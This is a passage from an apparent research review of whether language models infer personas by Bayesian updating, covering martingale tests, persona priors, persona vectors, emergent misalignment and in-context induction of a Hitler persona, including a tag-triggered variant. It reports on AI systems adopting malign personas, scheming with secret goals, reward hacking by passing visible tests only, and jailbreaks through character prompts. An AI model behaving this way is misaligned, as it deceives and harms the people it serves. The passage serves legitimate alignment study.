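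They then repeated the analysis on an instruction-tuned language model in Bigelow and colleagues' persona setting. The coefficients shifted with each further example much as a posterior would, but nobody knows the true prior over personas in such a model, so there was no exact posterior to compare them with. The tidy structure broke down when Yan and colleagues scattered a string of nested brackets through random symbols, so that no short stretch of text summarised what had come before. Ordinary conversation also has long-range structure, so the approach may not work there even though it worked on dice.

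Good predictions alone do not show what a network has inferred, because different posteriors can lead to the same prediction. In *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*, Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026) give a regression example in which two priors lead to the same best guess, although one posterior has a single peak and the other has two. Similarly, one model might be certain that it is writing a character who is rude half the time, while another might give equal probability to a character who is always rude and one who never is. Both give a rude next reply a probability of 50%, but over the next ten replies the first model will produce a mixture and the second will be rude throughout or not at all.

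Aswadi and colleagues therefore let a network continue a text many times and looked at where each continuation ended up. The spread of the endpoints estimates the network's posterior. They trained a transformer on sequences of ones and zeros, then gave it a sequence of 32 digits containing 5 ones, and the estimated posterior closely matched the exact one. With an empty prompt, the same procedure recovers the prior, much as Baker and colleagues did. The mathematical justification for the procedure doesn't cover conversations, because it applies only to sequences in which the order of items doesn't matter or in which only the steps from one item to the next matter.

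### The martingale test

*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) provides the best-known evidence against Bayesian updating. A Bayesian's prediction should be a martingale until new data arrive, meaning that its expected future value equals its present value.

They explain the test with a drug trial. Suppose a model has seen the results for 50 of 100 patients, and someone asks how likely the next patient is to recover. The model could answer directly, or it could first invent results for some of the remaining patients, add them to its context and then answer. The invented results contain no new information about the drug. They may push the answer up or down in a single run, but the average over many runs should equal the direct answer. If it doesn't, the model's updating does not follow Bayes' rule.

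The same principle underlies the earlier result that an ideal predictor's own writing shifts no weight between personas on average. Systematic violations of the principle would therefore matter for any agent that reads a long record of its own words.

Falck and colleagues ran the test on models from 2020 to 2023, from GPT-3 to GPT-4, using simulated coin flips, random numbers and a simple table of symptoms and diseases. After seeing 50 flips, most models passed when they generated 25 more, though GPT-4 was the main exception. Failures were more common when they generated 100. With random numbers from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. As they saw more data, two of the models also became certain more slowly than a Bayesian would. Falck and colleagues concluded that in-context learning is not Bayesian.

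These results come from older models, and the conclusion was broader than the test allowed. The test assumes that the order of the data doesn't matter, which is true of coin flips. But the flips a language model has seen were mostly written down by people, who avoid long runs and get bored. A reader who expected a human author would make different predictions at flip 60 and flip 150 and so fail the test, but could still be following Bayes' rule with a different hypothesis about the source. Small errors also accumulate, which is why Falck and colleagues kept most of their runs short. A model with a 1% chance of losing track at each flip has a 63% chance of doing so within 100 flips.

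Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, ran a test closer to ordinary use. They had Llama 3.1 8B answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly in one context, and recorded the exact probability of each option before every answer. On average, the probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Starting the context with five answers the model had given independently removed most of the drift.

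A settled model is not necessarily more accurate. On a benchmark of common-sense questions, Llama's accuracy was 78% when it answered directly but 50% when the researchers pooled its repeated answers. Pooled accuracy returned to 78% when the five independent answers came first. A model that always gave the same answer would pass the martingale test, and Kim and colleagues stress that passing is necessary for Bayesian inference but not sufficient.

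*Martingale Score* (2025) adapts the test to chains of reasoning by comparing a model's initial confidence with how that confidence changes after reasoning. A Bayesian's initial confidence should not predict the direction of the change, because it should already account for any evidence that could be foreseen. If models that start out leaning towards "yes" reliably become more confident in "yes", their reasoning is entrenching their initial view.

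### What reasoning adds

Most of these tests measure what a model does without reasoning first. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) tests the probabilities a model states, both with and without reasoning. In one task, the model has to identify a fictional protein from experiments. The prompt gives the prior on each of eight candidates and the probabilities of the experimental results, which is all the model needs to apply Bayes' rule. In the other task, the model plays twenty questions about animals, and the researchers compare its conclusions with those that follow from its own judgements about each answer.

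Without reasoning, none of the five models updated accurately in either task. Newer models often identified the most likely protein but gave it too much or too little probability. By the end of a run, the models put at least 30 percentage points less probability on the correct answer than an ideal Bayesian that also chose its own experiments.

With reasoning turned on, the three models that supported it came close to the exact posterior on the protein task, and one of them, Gemma 4 31B, stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions about animals. A harder version of the protein task cannot be solved exactly on paper. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly proposed a simulation for it, but had no way to run one and made up the output. When the researchers let it run Python, it wrote a working simulation and matched the ideal Bayesian.

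Filbry and colleagues also checked whether models' stated probabilities were coherent by looking for Dutch books, sets of bets that lose money whatever happens. For example, someone who assigns probabilities of 60% and 50% to two outcomes that can't both happen will pay 1.10 for a pair of bets that return at most 1. When the researchers asked for related probabilities in separate chats, more than half of the answers were exploitable in this way for almost every model and rule. When they asked within a single chat, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one case in 30 for Gemma 4 31B.

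This is encouraging for anyone who wants a model to analyse experiments, but it bears less directly on personas. A reasoning model that works out a posterior over proteins writes down the hypotheses, multiplies the probabilities and checks the sums, whereas a model that slides into a surly character does none of this. Persona selection, if it happens, happens within the network as it produces each token, so the results without reasoning are the closer comparison. Even those results concern probabilities that a model reports about an outside question, which may differ from the probabilities that govern its behaviour. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) draws this distinction explicitly. An agent's stated beliefs can also match its actions without obeying the rules of probability.

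### Long interactions

An agent's context may cover days of work, so it matters whether updating stays accurate as evidence accumulates. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, studied this in games with hidden information. In the simplest game, a model plays many rounds against an opponent who follows one of two known strategies, and the model has to infer which. Bayes' rule determines how far each of the opponent's moves should shift the log odds between the two. The researchers compared this ideal shift with the change in what the model said about its opponent and with the change in its internal belief, which they estimated with a probe trained on the model's activations.

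In early rounds, the internal beliefs of Llama 3.1 70B moved by about the right amount and followed Bayes' rule much more closely than the model's statements did. In later rounds, these beliefs moved too little. Across the models tested, the correlation between actual and ideal updates also fell, dropping below half its initial value by round 10 in this game and by the third turn in a poker game and a game of hidden identities.

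The shrinking updates fit Bigelow and colleagues' discount, under which each example counts for less than the one before, but the falling correlation does not. If a model gave every new piece of evidence a third of its proper weight, its updates would be too small but would still correlate perfectly with the ideal ones. The actual updates are noisier than that, perhaps partly because of where the evidence appears. The opponent's first and latest moves were the easiest to read from Llama's activations, and those in the middle were the hardest.

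Sobotka and colleagues also found that models make poor use of what they infer. In the simplest game, the best reply to the belief in the model's activations would have earned more than the model did in about 95% of games. When the researchers steered the activations towards a different belief about the opponent, the model's play moved in the expected direction in around 70% of trials, compared with 50% by chance. A probe can thus find information that the network barely uses, so finding a "persona weight" in a model's activations is not enough to show that it drives behaviour.

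### Which of these claims persona selection needs

The persona account does not require a model's stated beliefs to be coherent. A model can write as a character without having an opinion about which character it is writing, just as a novelist can write without assigning probabilities to characters. The Dutch books that Filbry and colleagues found across separate chats are therefore no objection to the account.

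The persona account claims that a single weight on a persona affects many behaviours, so that evidence from one brings out the others, as when biographical facts about Hitler elicit his opinions. A curve fitted to one behaviour is too little evidence for this. Bigelow and colleagues show that answers to one personality questionnaire change predictably after examples from the same questionnaire, but a model that had learned only how to fill in that questionnaire would produce the same curve.

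The persona account therefore needs a modest version of the claim that the network computes a posterior. The network must combine evidence into something like a weight on each character, though the weight need not be exact. That weight must also govern behaviour that the examples never showed, including which goals the model pursues. The best evidence for this so far comes from Yan and colleagues' small transformers, and their result for personas is suggestive.

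A direct test would measure several behaviours using the same set of prompts. Researchers could give a model examples of psychopathic answers, find how many it takes for its yes-or-no answers to cross over, and check whether its advice to a friend, or its choices as an agent with a budget, change at a similar number. If a single weight on the psychopathic character controls all these behaviours, one b and one γ should predict every crossover, after allowing for how strongly each behaviour indicates that character. If the agent's choices never change, the examples have taught the model only how to answer a questionnaire.

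Arguments from a persona's prior also depend on how quickly additional evidence loses weight. With b = −12 and γ = 1, the crossover is at 12 examples if α = 0, 35 if α = 0.3 and 144 if α = 0.5. An error in α would not change the ranking of two personas that are equally easy to recognise, but it would invalidate a forecast of how much text a deployed model can safely read.

The discount matters most when each example is only weak evidence for a persona. Suppose each example favours a scheming persona very slightly, with γ = 0.01, and its log prior odds are again −12. With no discount, it would take 1,200 examples to make the schemer more probable than not. With α = 0.3, it would take about 25,000. If evidence is discounted this way, the prior matters even more for hidden goals than the simple log-odds sum implies. However, Bigelow and colleagues' data stop at 128 examples, and nobody has checked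 whether the same exponent holds over the length of an agent's working context.

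## What prior over personas and goals training leaves in a model

When a goal leaves few traces in text, a model's inference about that goal depends heavily on its prior over personas. Nobody can read this prior directly from the model's weights, so researchers have to infer it from what the model writes, how it responds to text, or its activations.

### Ways to measure a persona prior

The simplest way to estimate this prior is to give a model a neutral prompt many times and count how often each persona appears. This works for common personas, but one with a probability of one in a million will probably not appear in a thousand replies. The count also depends on the prompt. Chat formatting is evidence that an assistant is about to speak, so the result is a prior for chats and may not hold elsewhere.

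Researchers can also count how much in-character text it takes to bring out a persona, or how much contrary text it takes to override one that fine-tuning has instilled. But a persona may appear quickly either because its prior is high or because each line of its text is distinctive. Bigelow and colleagues' fitted intercept b separates these two causes if their formula is right.

Surprise offers another route. A model's surprise at a token is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave that token. Suppose persona z wrote a text x. Let P_z(x) be the probability of the text under that persona, and P(x) its probability under a neutral prompt. Rearranging Bayes' rule gives

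$$\log\frac{P_z(x)}{P(x)}=\log\frac{p(z\mid x)}{p(z)}$$

The left side is the total extra surprise of a reader who did not know who was writing. This total levels off at log(1/p(z)) once the text has made the persona nearly certain. For the surly character, with prior odds of 1,000 to 1 against it, the limit is 6.9 nats. A more distinctive character would reach its limit in fewer words, but the limit would still depend only on the prior.

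*The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (G., 2026) measured this kind of surprise in Llama 3.1 70B. The model first took on three personas, a noir detective, a pirate captain and a drill sergeant, and answered a question about looking at the stars in each. The paper then measured the model's surprise at each answer under the original prompt and under a generic prompt describing a helpful assistant. Over the first 20 tokens, average surprise was two to three times as high under the generic prompt, but the gap had narrowed considerably by token 80.

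This is what should happen if the model starts out expecting the Assistant and gradually infers a pirate, though G. calls the Bayesian reading speculative. But the curves are running averages, so a few odd words at the start would produce a similar shape, because the ordinary words that follow would dilute them. The total extra surprise would be more informative. It should level off if the model has fully inferred the pirate, and keep climbing if the model never fully captures the pirate's voice.

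### What pretraining supplies

Most of the characters in pretraining text are human, and small slips show that models draw on them even when speaking as an AI. Marks and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 4.5 referred to "our ancestors" when explaining why humans crave sugar. A Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer that it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. Post-training seems unlikely to have rewarded either answer. Nonhuman characters contribute too, since features that represent chatbots such as Alexa, or computer-controlled characters in video games, are often active in ordinary chats.

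A feature is a direction in a model's activations. Researchers find features with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations into many parts, only a few of which are active at once. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, took 23 features that made four open models misaligned when amplified, and searched a million web documents for the text that activated each one most. They found fan pages about villains, accounts of domination and abuse, and a lot of mocking opinion writing. They used web documents because the models' developers have not published their training data. The search therefore shows which text activates the features, but doesn't establish whether similar text in the training data produced them.

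The same study suggests that training a chatbot on text featuring villains is not enough to make it behave like one. Vetter and colleagues fine-tuned models on the human-written documents, paired with suitable prompts. At most 4.6% of answers were misaligned, and the model that reached this rate was incoherent about a third of the time. They also fine-tuned Gemma 3 27B on new questions and answers that GPT-4o-mini generated from the same documents. This model gave misaligned answers 10.4% of the time, with little incoherence. When the questions and answers were generated from random documents instead, the rate was 4.0%.

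They suggest that fine-tuning may attach an existing persona to the assistant role. If so, how readily a model writes villains is separate from the probability it assigns to the Assistant being one. A good model for a novelist would write villains readily but assign a low probability to the Assistant being a villain. The result doesn't settle whether this interpretation is correct, because the synthetic pairs also differed from web text in format and phrasing.

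### Changing the stories about AI

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested whether text about AI affects how a model portrays an AI. The study compared four 6.9-billion-parameter models, each pretrained on about 550 billion tokens. One was trained on ordinary web text, and another on similar text filtered to remove most discussion of AI. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems facing high-stakes choices behaved badly in one model's data and well in the other's.

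Each question cast the model as an AI assistant, described a situation and offered two actions. The bad action, such as avoiding shutdown or acquiring resources, would help an AI pursue almost any unintended goal. The synthetic documents covered the situations in 2,671 questions but not those in the other 1,503. The table shows how often each base model chose the bad action.

| Pretraining text | Situations the documents covered | Situations they left out |
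|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

On the log-odds scale, the benign documents shifted the first column by 2.1 nats and the malign ones by 0.24. The benign effect was just as large for situations that no document described, so memorised answers can't explain it. The malign effect did not carry over to those situations at all.

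A model choosing at random would score 50%, so the 45% figure may partly reflect a small model with no strong tendency either way when predicting what an AI would do. It does not mean that nearly half the AI characters the model can produce are malign. But the filtered model's lower score suggests that ordinary writing about AI does make malign choices more likely.

Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same post-training. With a system prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model trained with benign documents chose the bad action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. Adding benign documents only in the last 1% of base training still gave much of the benefit, with a bad-action rate of 15.2% after post-training, compared with 13.2% when they were added throughout.

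Surprisingly, the model trained on the malign documents throughout pretraining behaved better after post-training than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that bad behaviour may be easier to train out of a model that represents it clearly. Some versions that received the malign documents late were more malign after post-training, but the main one was not, so Marks and colleagues oversimplify when they summarise the study as showing that malign descriptions lead to a more malign assistant.

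### Where the Assistant sits among other characters

Post-training has to select one character from the many a model learns in pretraining. *The Assistant Axis* locates that character in the activations of three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers had each model play 275 roles and averaged its activations for each role. The roles differed most along a direction with bards, ghosts and leviathans at one end and consultants, reviewers and analysts at the other. The default Assistant sat close to the consultants' end. The paper defines the axis as the Assistant's average activation minus the average over all the roles.

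Much of this direction predates post-training. Adding the axis from post-trained models to the corresponding base models made their completions of phrases like "My job is to" describe therapists and consultants more often, and people with a religious purpose less often. So the base models already had a direction for helpful professionals, and its association with being an AI seems to have come later.

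To study drift, the researchers had other models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. Coding and writing help kept the models near the Assistant's end, while emotional and self-reflective conversations moved them well away from it, even without a jailbreak attempt. Moving away made harmful answers more likely, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. But distance from the Assistant is a poor measure of malice, since an angel and a demon persona were about equally far away and only the demon posed much risk.

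The drift fits the Bayesian account poorly in one respect. If the model were summing log odds, each message would determine how far the odds move, while their level would depend on the whole conversation so far. But the user's latest message explained 53–77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, and only about 10% of the variation in how far it had moved since the previous reply. This looks more like a model reacting to the kind of message it just received than one accumulating evidence about its own character. The objection isn't decisive, because the latest message also reflects the earlier conversation, and position on the axis may not be proportional to log odds.

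G. found a different sign of the Assistant's special status when testing whether Llama recognises its own writing. The model played 22 characters and wrote one-sentence news summaries as each. It then judged whether it had written the summaries, answering as each character and as the Assistant. As the Assistant, it put the probability that it had written the librarian's summaries at 0.89, and the pirate's at 0.05.

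When the model judged texts as a distinctive character, such as a dragon, it tended to claim a text as its own if that character was less uncertain about each next token than the Assistant would have been. G. tried other personas in place of the Assistant as the standard of comparison, and for seven of the eight most distinctive characters, the Assistant was among the best three of 23 candidates.

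If the Assistant holds most of the prior weight, it is the main alternative to any other character, so the persona account would lead us to expect roughly this result. But G. proposes an explanation that doesn't involve weight. A prompt such as "You are a dragon" may work by adding a change to the Assistant's activations, which would make the Assistant the one alternative the network can easily compute. For characters close to the Assistant, the Assistant was among the worst baselines. The study's evidence on this point is also correlational.

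### Whether other personas are gone or only less likely

Under Bayes' rule, enough text can bring out a persona with a prior weight of one in a billion, but not one with a prior weight of zero.

Jailbreaks are the clearest evidence that post-training leaves some prior weight on other personas. In the *Assistant Axis* experiments, prompts that told the models to play a harmful character succeeded 65–89% of the time, compared with 0.5–4.5% for the same kinds of harmful question without the character. Arora and colleagues' fits also support this, since instruction tuning lowered the prior on bad behaviour but enough examples still brought it out.

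Chen and colleagues (2025) introduced persona vectors, which make it possible to follow a trait through training. Each is a steering vector built from replies that show a trait and replies that show its opposite. Adding the vector strengthens the trait, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that subtracting it can suppress a trait that fine-tuning has introduced. Chen and colleagues also found that training data, system prompts and examples in context all move a model along the same vectors, a finding that Marks and colleagues stress. This supports treating training and context as evidence on a single scale.

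*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* applied the method to 17 stages of pretraining in OLMo-3 7B, an open model. Usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining. The evil vector reached full strength after about 12 billion tokens, while the humour vector had barely emerged by the end. The earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the final ones (1 would mean the same direction), but they could still steer the finished chat model.

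Post-training weakened the traits at different stages. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example dialogues, reduced only the effect of the impoliteness vector. The effects of the evil and sycophancy vectors fell at the next stage, direct preference optimisation. The researchers conclude that post-training only changes how strongly a model expresses personas set in pretraining. Results from their second model, Apertus 8B, only partly fit this conclusion. Evil vectors from before the model had trained on 13 trillion tokens had almost no effect on its chat version, although later ones still worked.

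Steering can also overstate how likely a persona is to appear in ordinary use. If adding a vector makes a model write cruel replies, the network can still turn that direction into cruelty, but this doesn't show that any ordinary text would push the activations there. A model could still be able to express a persona whose weight in real conversations is negligible.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for what changes in a model when a disfavoured persona returns. They compared GPT-4o's features before and after fine-tuning on bad advice, then steered with the features whose activation had increased most to test their effects. A "toxic persona" feature had the strongest effect. Amplifying it made the original model misaligned, and suppressing it made the fine-tuned models behave better. In pretraining text, the feature responded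 most to quotations from morally dubious characters, and in chats, to jailbreaks that ask for a persona. Many of the next strongest features concerned sarcasm, so some "evil" answers may come from a persona closer to a satirist.

The toxic feature became substantially more active when as few as 5% of the training examples were bad, although the models still scored zero for misalignment at that level. Similarly, the surly character's log odds in the table climbed steadily for several lines before its probability became noticeable. An internal measure might therefore detect a change in the persona prior that counting misaligned replies would miss. The bad training also did not erase the Assistant persona. A model that had become misaligned through training on insecure code behaved almost normally again after another 35 short training steps on secure code.

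To isolate a persona, Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, ran Qwen2.5 14B twice on the same reply, once after a prompt that described the speaker as reckless and once after a prompt that described the same speaker as careful. The reply was identical, so the difference in activations reflected who was supposed to be speaking. The differences for four unrelated subjects, including medicine and code, lay largely in the same small set of directions.

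Removing those directions from the activations throughout a harmful fine-tune cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero (removing random directions left the rate at 27.5%). Adding them to the original model, without fine-tuning, made up to 45.4% of answers misaligned. Nadaf also tried to edit the persona out of a fine-tuned model's weights, but adding the same amount of those directions still brought the misalignment back, as we'd expect if the edit had hidden the persona without removing it.

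The zero is weaker evidence than it seems because the fine-tuned model also failed to learn the narrow bad behaviour, so it may have lost the capacity to represent any bad character. Nadaf also took the "pre-existing" directions from a model that had already been through post-training. They existed before the harmful fine-tune but may not date from pretraining.

These findings suggest that training lowers the weights of personas rather than removing them, but the methods are biased towards that result. Marks and colleagues warn of a streetlight effect: representations that a model reuses from pretraining may be easier to interpret than ones it learns later, so researchers will find more of them. Wang and colleagues trained their autoencoder on pretraining data, so it could only describe a fine-tuned model using features found in that data. Vetter and colleagues tracked changes in existing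 features, and say that their method cannot detect new ones. Both methods could miss a drive that reinforcement learning had built from scratch.

Steering shows that the reused features matter, but not how much other factors do. When Nadaf removed the persona directions from a model that was already misaligned, instead of during its training, misalignment fell by only 36%. The remaining misalignment may have other causes, or the intervention may be weaker at that stage. To find out, researchers could use a crosscoder, which fits features to two models jointly, to look for features that exist only after training. They could then test whether steering with those features changes behaviour that no inherited persona explains.

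### Which goals come with a character

A goal's prior probability depends on both the prior probability of each persona and how likely that persona is to have the goal. Training can change either.

Some characters, such as the villain of a familiar story, come with a goal. Others, such as a contractor, take their goal from the job, so the same diligent persona may protect a network in one job and attack one in another. Still others have a temperament but no settled aim. When a model portrays an ambitious AI, for example, the goal of that ambition may be undetermined until something in the context, or a chance choice of words, settles it.

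In the paperclip example, Marks and colleagues wrote the opening words of Claude Opus 4's reasoning. Those words already established that there was a secret goal, so the model only had to fill in what the goal was.

Suppose, for illustration, that the model gives a probability of one in 10,000 to the Assistant having a secret goal, and that 30% of Assistants with secret goals want paperclips. The probability of the paperclip goal is then 0.003% before the opening words. If only an Assistant with a secret goal would write those words, the probability rises to 30% after them. The example is therefore evidence about the 30%, but almost none about the one in 10,000. Sampling many continuations would show which other secret goals the model associates with an AI, and how often.

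Marks and colleagues also mention that AI assistants early in post-training sometimes say they want to take over the world to make as many paperclips as possible. This is better evidence about the prior if nobody had told those models that they had a secret goal. It suggests that the stock character of the paperclip-maximizing AI and its goal have appreciable weight in the prior before post-training reduces that weight.

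Most of the other measurements concern traits and don't identify a goal. Tice and colleagues chose bad actions that would serve almost any unintended goal, so their percentages are little help in telling which goal a model would pursue. The evil vector mixes characters with quite different aims. *Tracing Persona Vectors* sorted the replies behind it and found that some characters did harm as a means to something else and others did it for pleasure. Vetter and colleagues found similar variety in Gemma 2 9B, where one feature brought out dreams of world domination and another rigid rules about how men and women should behave.

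A low weight on malign personas therefore doesn't guarantee a low weight on harmful goals, since a task can give an otherwise decent persona a harmful goal. To separate the persona's effect on goals from the task's, researchers could give a model money, tools and a long time with no stated aim, and record what it works towards. They could then repeat this with the persona fixed and the task varied, and again with the task fixed and the persona varied. A better estimate of the persona prior would help predict the model's aims if they vary with the persona, but would help much less if they vary with the task.

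## Whether a few narrow facts can select a broad persona

A persona with a very low prior can still become the most probable one if it explains the evidence much better than the alternatives. Suppose a model reads several answers from one speaker, who was born in Austria near the German border and has certain musical tastes and daily habits. Each answer could be incidental, but together they might point to one man. A model that inferred his identity could then answer as him on every other subject.

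### Why one character can beat many quirks

Bayes' rule compares broad hypotheses by their *marginal likelihood*, which is how well a hypothesis predicts all the evidence, averaged over its possible details. If θ stands for the details of hypothesis H, then

$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n\mid H)=\int P(x_1,\dots,x_n\mid\theta,H)\,p(\theta\mid H)\,d\theta=\prod_{i=1}^{n}P(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1},H)$$

Each term in the product on the right is the probability of one fact under H, given the facts before it. The hypothesis that the speaker is some historical figure predicts the first fact badly, because there are thousands of candidates. After a few facts, only a handful of candidates fit, and they predict the rest well. The hypothesis that the speaker has a set of unrelated quirks never improves this way, because knowing one quirk doesn't help predict the next.

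Suppose, for illustration, that a persona has a prior of 1 in 10,000 and predicts each fact with probability 0.9. Its rival is the ordinary Assistant with a separate quirk behind each fact. Each quirk has a prior of 1 in 10, independently of the others, and always produces its fact. After n facts, the odds of the persona against the quirks are

$$\frac{10^{-4}\times 0.9^{\,n}}{0.1^{\,n}}=\frac{9^{\,n}}{10{,}000}$$

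| Facts | Persona (prior × likelihood) | Quirks | Probability of the persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00009 | 0.1 | 0.09% |
| 3 | 0.000073 | 0.001 | 6.8% |
| 4 | 0.000066 | 0.0001 | 39.6% |
| 5 | 0.000059 | 0.00001 | 85.5% |
| 6 | 0.000053 | 0.000001 | 98.2% |

Separate quirks are the more probable explanation for up to four facts, but the persona becomes more probable at the fifth. The persona's improbability counts against it only once, whereas every new fact requires another improbable quirk. Statisticians call this preference for the more economical explanation a Bayesian Occam's razor.

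The crossover depends heavily on the prior probability of each quirk. If each had a prior of 1 in 2, the persona would not become the more probable explanation until the sixteenth fact. A poorly fitting fact, with a probability of only 0.01 under the persona, lowers the persona's odds by a factor of ten, slightly more than one fitting fact raises them.

Occam's razor doesn't favor a broad persona over a single narrow rule that covers all the facts. If every fact is a piece of bad medical advice, "gives bad medical advice" predicts them about as well as "is malicious" does, and it also needs only one assumption, so the choice depends on the priors.

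### What narrow fine-tuning does

Interest in this question began with Betley and colleagues' fine-tuning on insecure code. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), which summarises their study, the resulting misalignment was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, and training on secure code did not produce it. The later work on weird generalisation found that the data need not be harmful. The Hitler persona came from 90 innocuous facts, and fine-tuning on outdated bird names led a model to write as though it were living in the nineteenth century.

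Political views can spread in the same way. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat fine-tuned models on 200 dry economics questions with left-leaning or right-leaning answers. The models then took left-wing or right-wing positions on subjects far from economics. Fine-tuning on answers about music, such as a preference for country music, had a similar effect.

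Occam's razor explains the Hitler result well, because no obvious narrow rule covers a birthplace, a taste in music and a daily routine. It doesn't explain the insecure code result. The narrow rule "write insecure code" fits every training example there, so something else must favour the broad solution.

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) investigated why models trained to misbehave on one subject can become broadly misaligned. Experts they surveyed beforehand had failed to predict this effect. The models could learn to misbehave only on the training subject, but this required adding a penalty based on Kullback–Leibler divergence. General misalignment achieved lower loss than the narrow kind, withstood perturbations better, and had more influence on text from the pretraining distribution.

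The last of these findings fits the persona account, since general villainy is a common pattern in human writing. The other two concern the training prior, because an optimiser tends to reach a stable, efficient solution whether or not that solution represents a character. The study therefore explains why broad misalignment is easier to learn, but it does not show that the model inferred who would write such data.

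Personas spread beyond their training domain in a regular way. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) compares how often a fine-tuned persona appears inside its training domain and outside it. On a scale that stretches out probabilities near 0 and 1, results from five models fall along approximately the same straight line. A single underlying weight on the persona would produce this pattern. But in several models, updating only the early layers made the line steeper, so the persona appeared more often outside the training domain for the same rate inside it. Evidence in the data can't explain that difference, which comes from where training changed the network.

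### Tying a trait to its prompt

In *inoculation prompting*, developers who have to train on flawed data add an instruction that requests the flaw, then remove the instruction when they deploy the model. The technique relies on bad behaviour being little evidence about the Assistant when the behaviour was requested.

In one experiment in *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), models were trained on insecure code under a system prompt that described them as malicious and evil. Afterwards they showed no emergent misalignment with an ordinary system prompt or with none, but the prompt "You are evil" brought it back. "You write insecure code" also did so to some degree, and even prompts about writing secure code had some effect. A prompt about writing secure code should not be evidence of malice, so it probably had this effect because any mention of writing code resembled the training data closely enough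 to bring back what the models had learned.

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, tested what keeps a trait confined to the system prompt it was trained under. They fine-tuned 120 small models, each under one of 15 prompts, to show one of four behaviours, such as mentioning goblins or flattering the user. Before training, they measured how far each prompt moved the model's activations from their default state. Behaviour learned under a prompt close to the default, such as "You are a helpful assistant", spread widely to other prompts, while behaviour learned under a distant prompt tended to stay confined to it. The correlation between a prompt's distance and how confined the behaviour was came to 0.72 for Qwen3 4B and 0.59 for Llama 3.1 8B.

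They also changed the distance directly, by first training a model to answer under a playful prompt just as it would by default. They then taught it reward hacking under that prompt, here meaning writing code that passes the visible tests but fails the hidden ones. Reward hacking was normally 18.5 percentage points more common under the training prompt than under others, but the first step removed this gap. For goblins, the gap shrank only from 61.9 points to 51.3.

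On the persona account, what a model learns about a character similar to the Assistant also applies to the Assistant. The experiment supports this, but a simpler explanation is that a network that processes two prompts similarly will carry behaviour from one to the other, whatever its activations represent.

### Harmless facts about Hitler in the context

Berczi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *In-context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*, tested whether the facts about Hitler could select his persona without any training. They placed up to 32 of the facts, written as questions and answers, in the context of Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4.1. No single fact was objectionable, and none concerned politics or ethics. They then asked five questions about identity, such as the speaker's name and birthplace, and five open questions on unrelated matters, such as what the model would do as ruler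 of the world. They repeated each question 20 times in fresh conversations and used GPT-4o-mini to score the answers.

Llama identified as Hitler about half the time after six facts and nearly always after 15, following an S-shaped curve that fits Bigelow and colleagues' formula. GPT-4.1's rate levelled off at about 90%. As identification rose, alignment scores on the open questions fell. GPT-4.1's score dropped to 70–80 out of 100. For Llama, the post's summary reports a fall from about 92 to 53, but its main results give a score of 20–30 after 32 facts, with no explanation for the difference. On a broader set of 38 questions, many of which have little to do with Hitler's views, Llama's score fell from 91 to 74. Qwen3 Next 80B and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 120B showed the same pattern. Qwen was less susceptible than Llama, and GPT-OSS was the least susceptible.

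The researchers could also make the persona depend on a trigger. They mixed the Hitler facts, each enclosed in a pair of formatting tags, with an equal number of untagged answers from an ordinary AI. Llama then answered as Hitler nearly every time a question had the tags, and stayed much closer to the Assistant otherwise. Swapping the tags reversed the result. The model had inferred which characters could appear and when each one would.

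In another experiment, Berczi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the Hitler facts for five epochs (passes through the data), then gave it contrary evidence in context, such as an answer explaining that an AI doesn't need glasses. This evidence recovered 68% of the lost alignment after two epochs of fine-tuning, but only 14% after five. They conclude that training had concentrated the prior so much that context no longer shifted it.

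The contrary evidence may, however, have moved the log odds of the Hitler persona about as far after five epochs as after two. This estimate assumes that the loss of alignment is proportional to the weight on that persona, and that the rate of identification measures that weight. After two epochs, the model identified as Hitler 71% of the time, so recovering 68% of the loss means the weight fell to about 23%, a shift of 2.1 nats. After five epochs, it did so 99% of the time, so recovering 14% means the weight fell to about 85%, a shift of 2.9 nats. The second shift would have had much less visible effect because the persona's initial weight was so high. The estimate is rough because, with 100 replies, a measured rate of 99% is compatible with true rates from about 95% to nearly 100%, a range of more than 3 nats.

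In a fine-tuned model with a tagged persona, contrary evidence inside the tags cut identification as Hitler from 60% to zero, but the same evidence without tags raised it to 72%. Berczi and colleagues take this as a sign that the model keeps separate posteriors for the two settings. However, if the posteriors were fully separate, the untagged evidence would not have affected the tagged persona. The untagged answers may have strengthened the rule that only tagged questions are answered as Hitler. The rise may also be chance, since a difference of 12 points is less than two standard errors if each rate comes from 100 replies.

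### Facts that selected nobody

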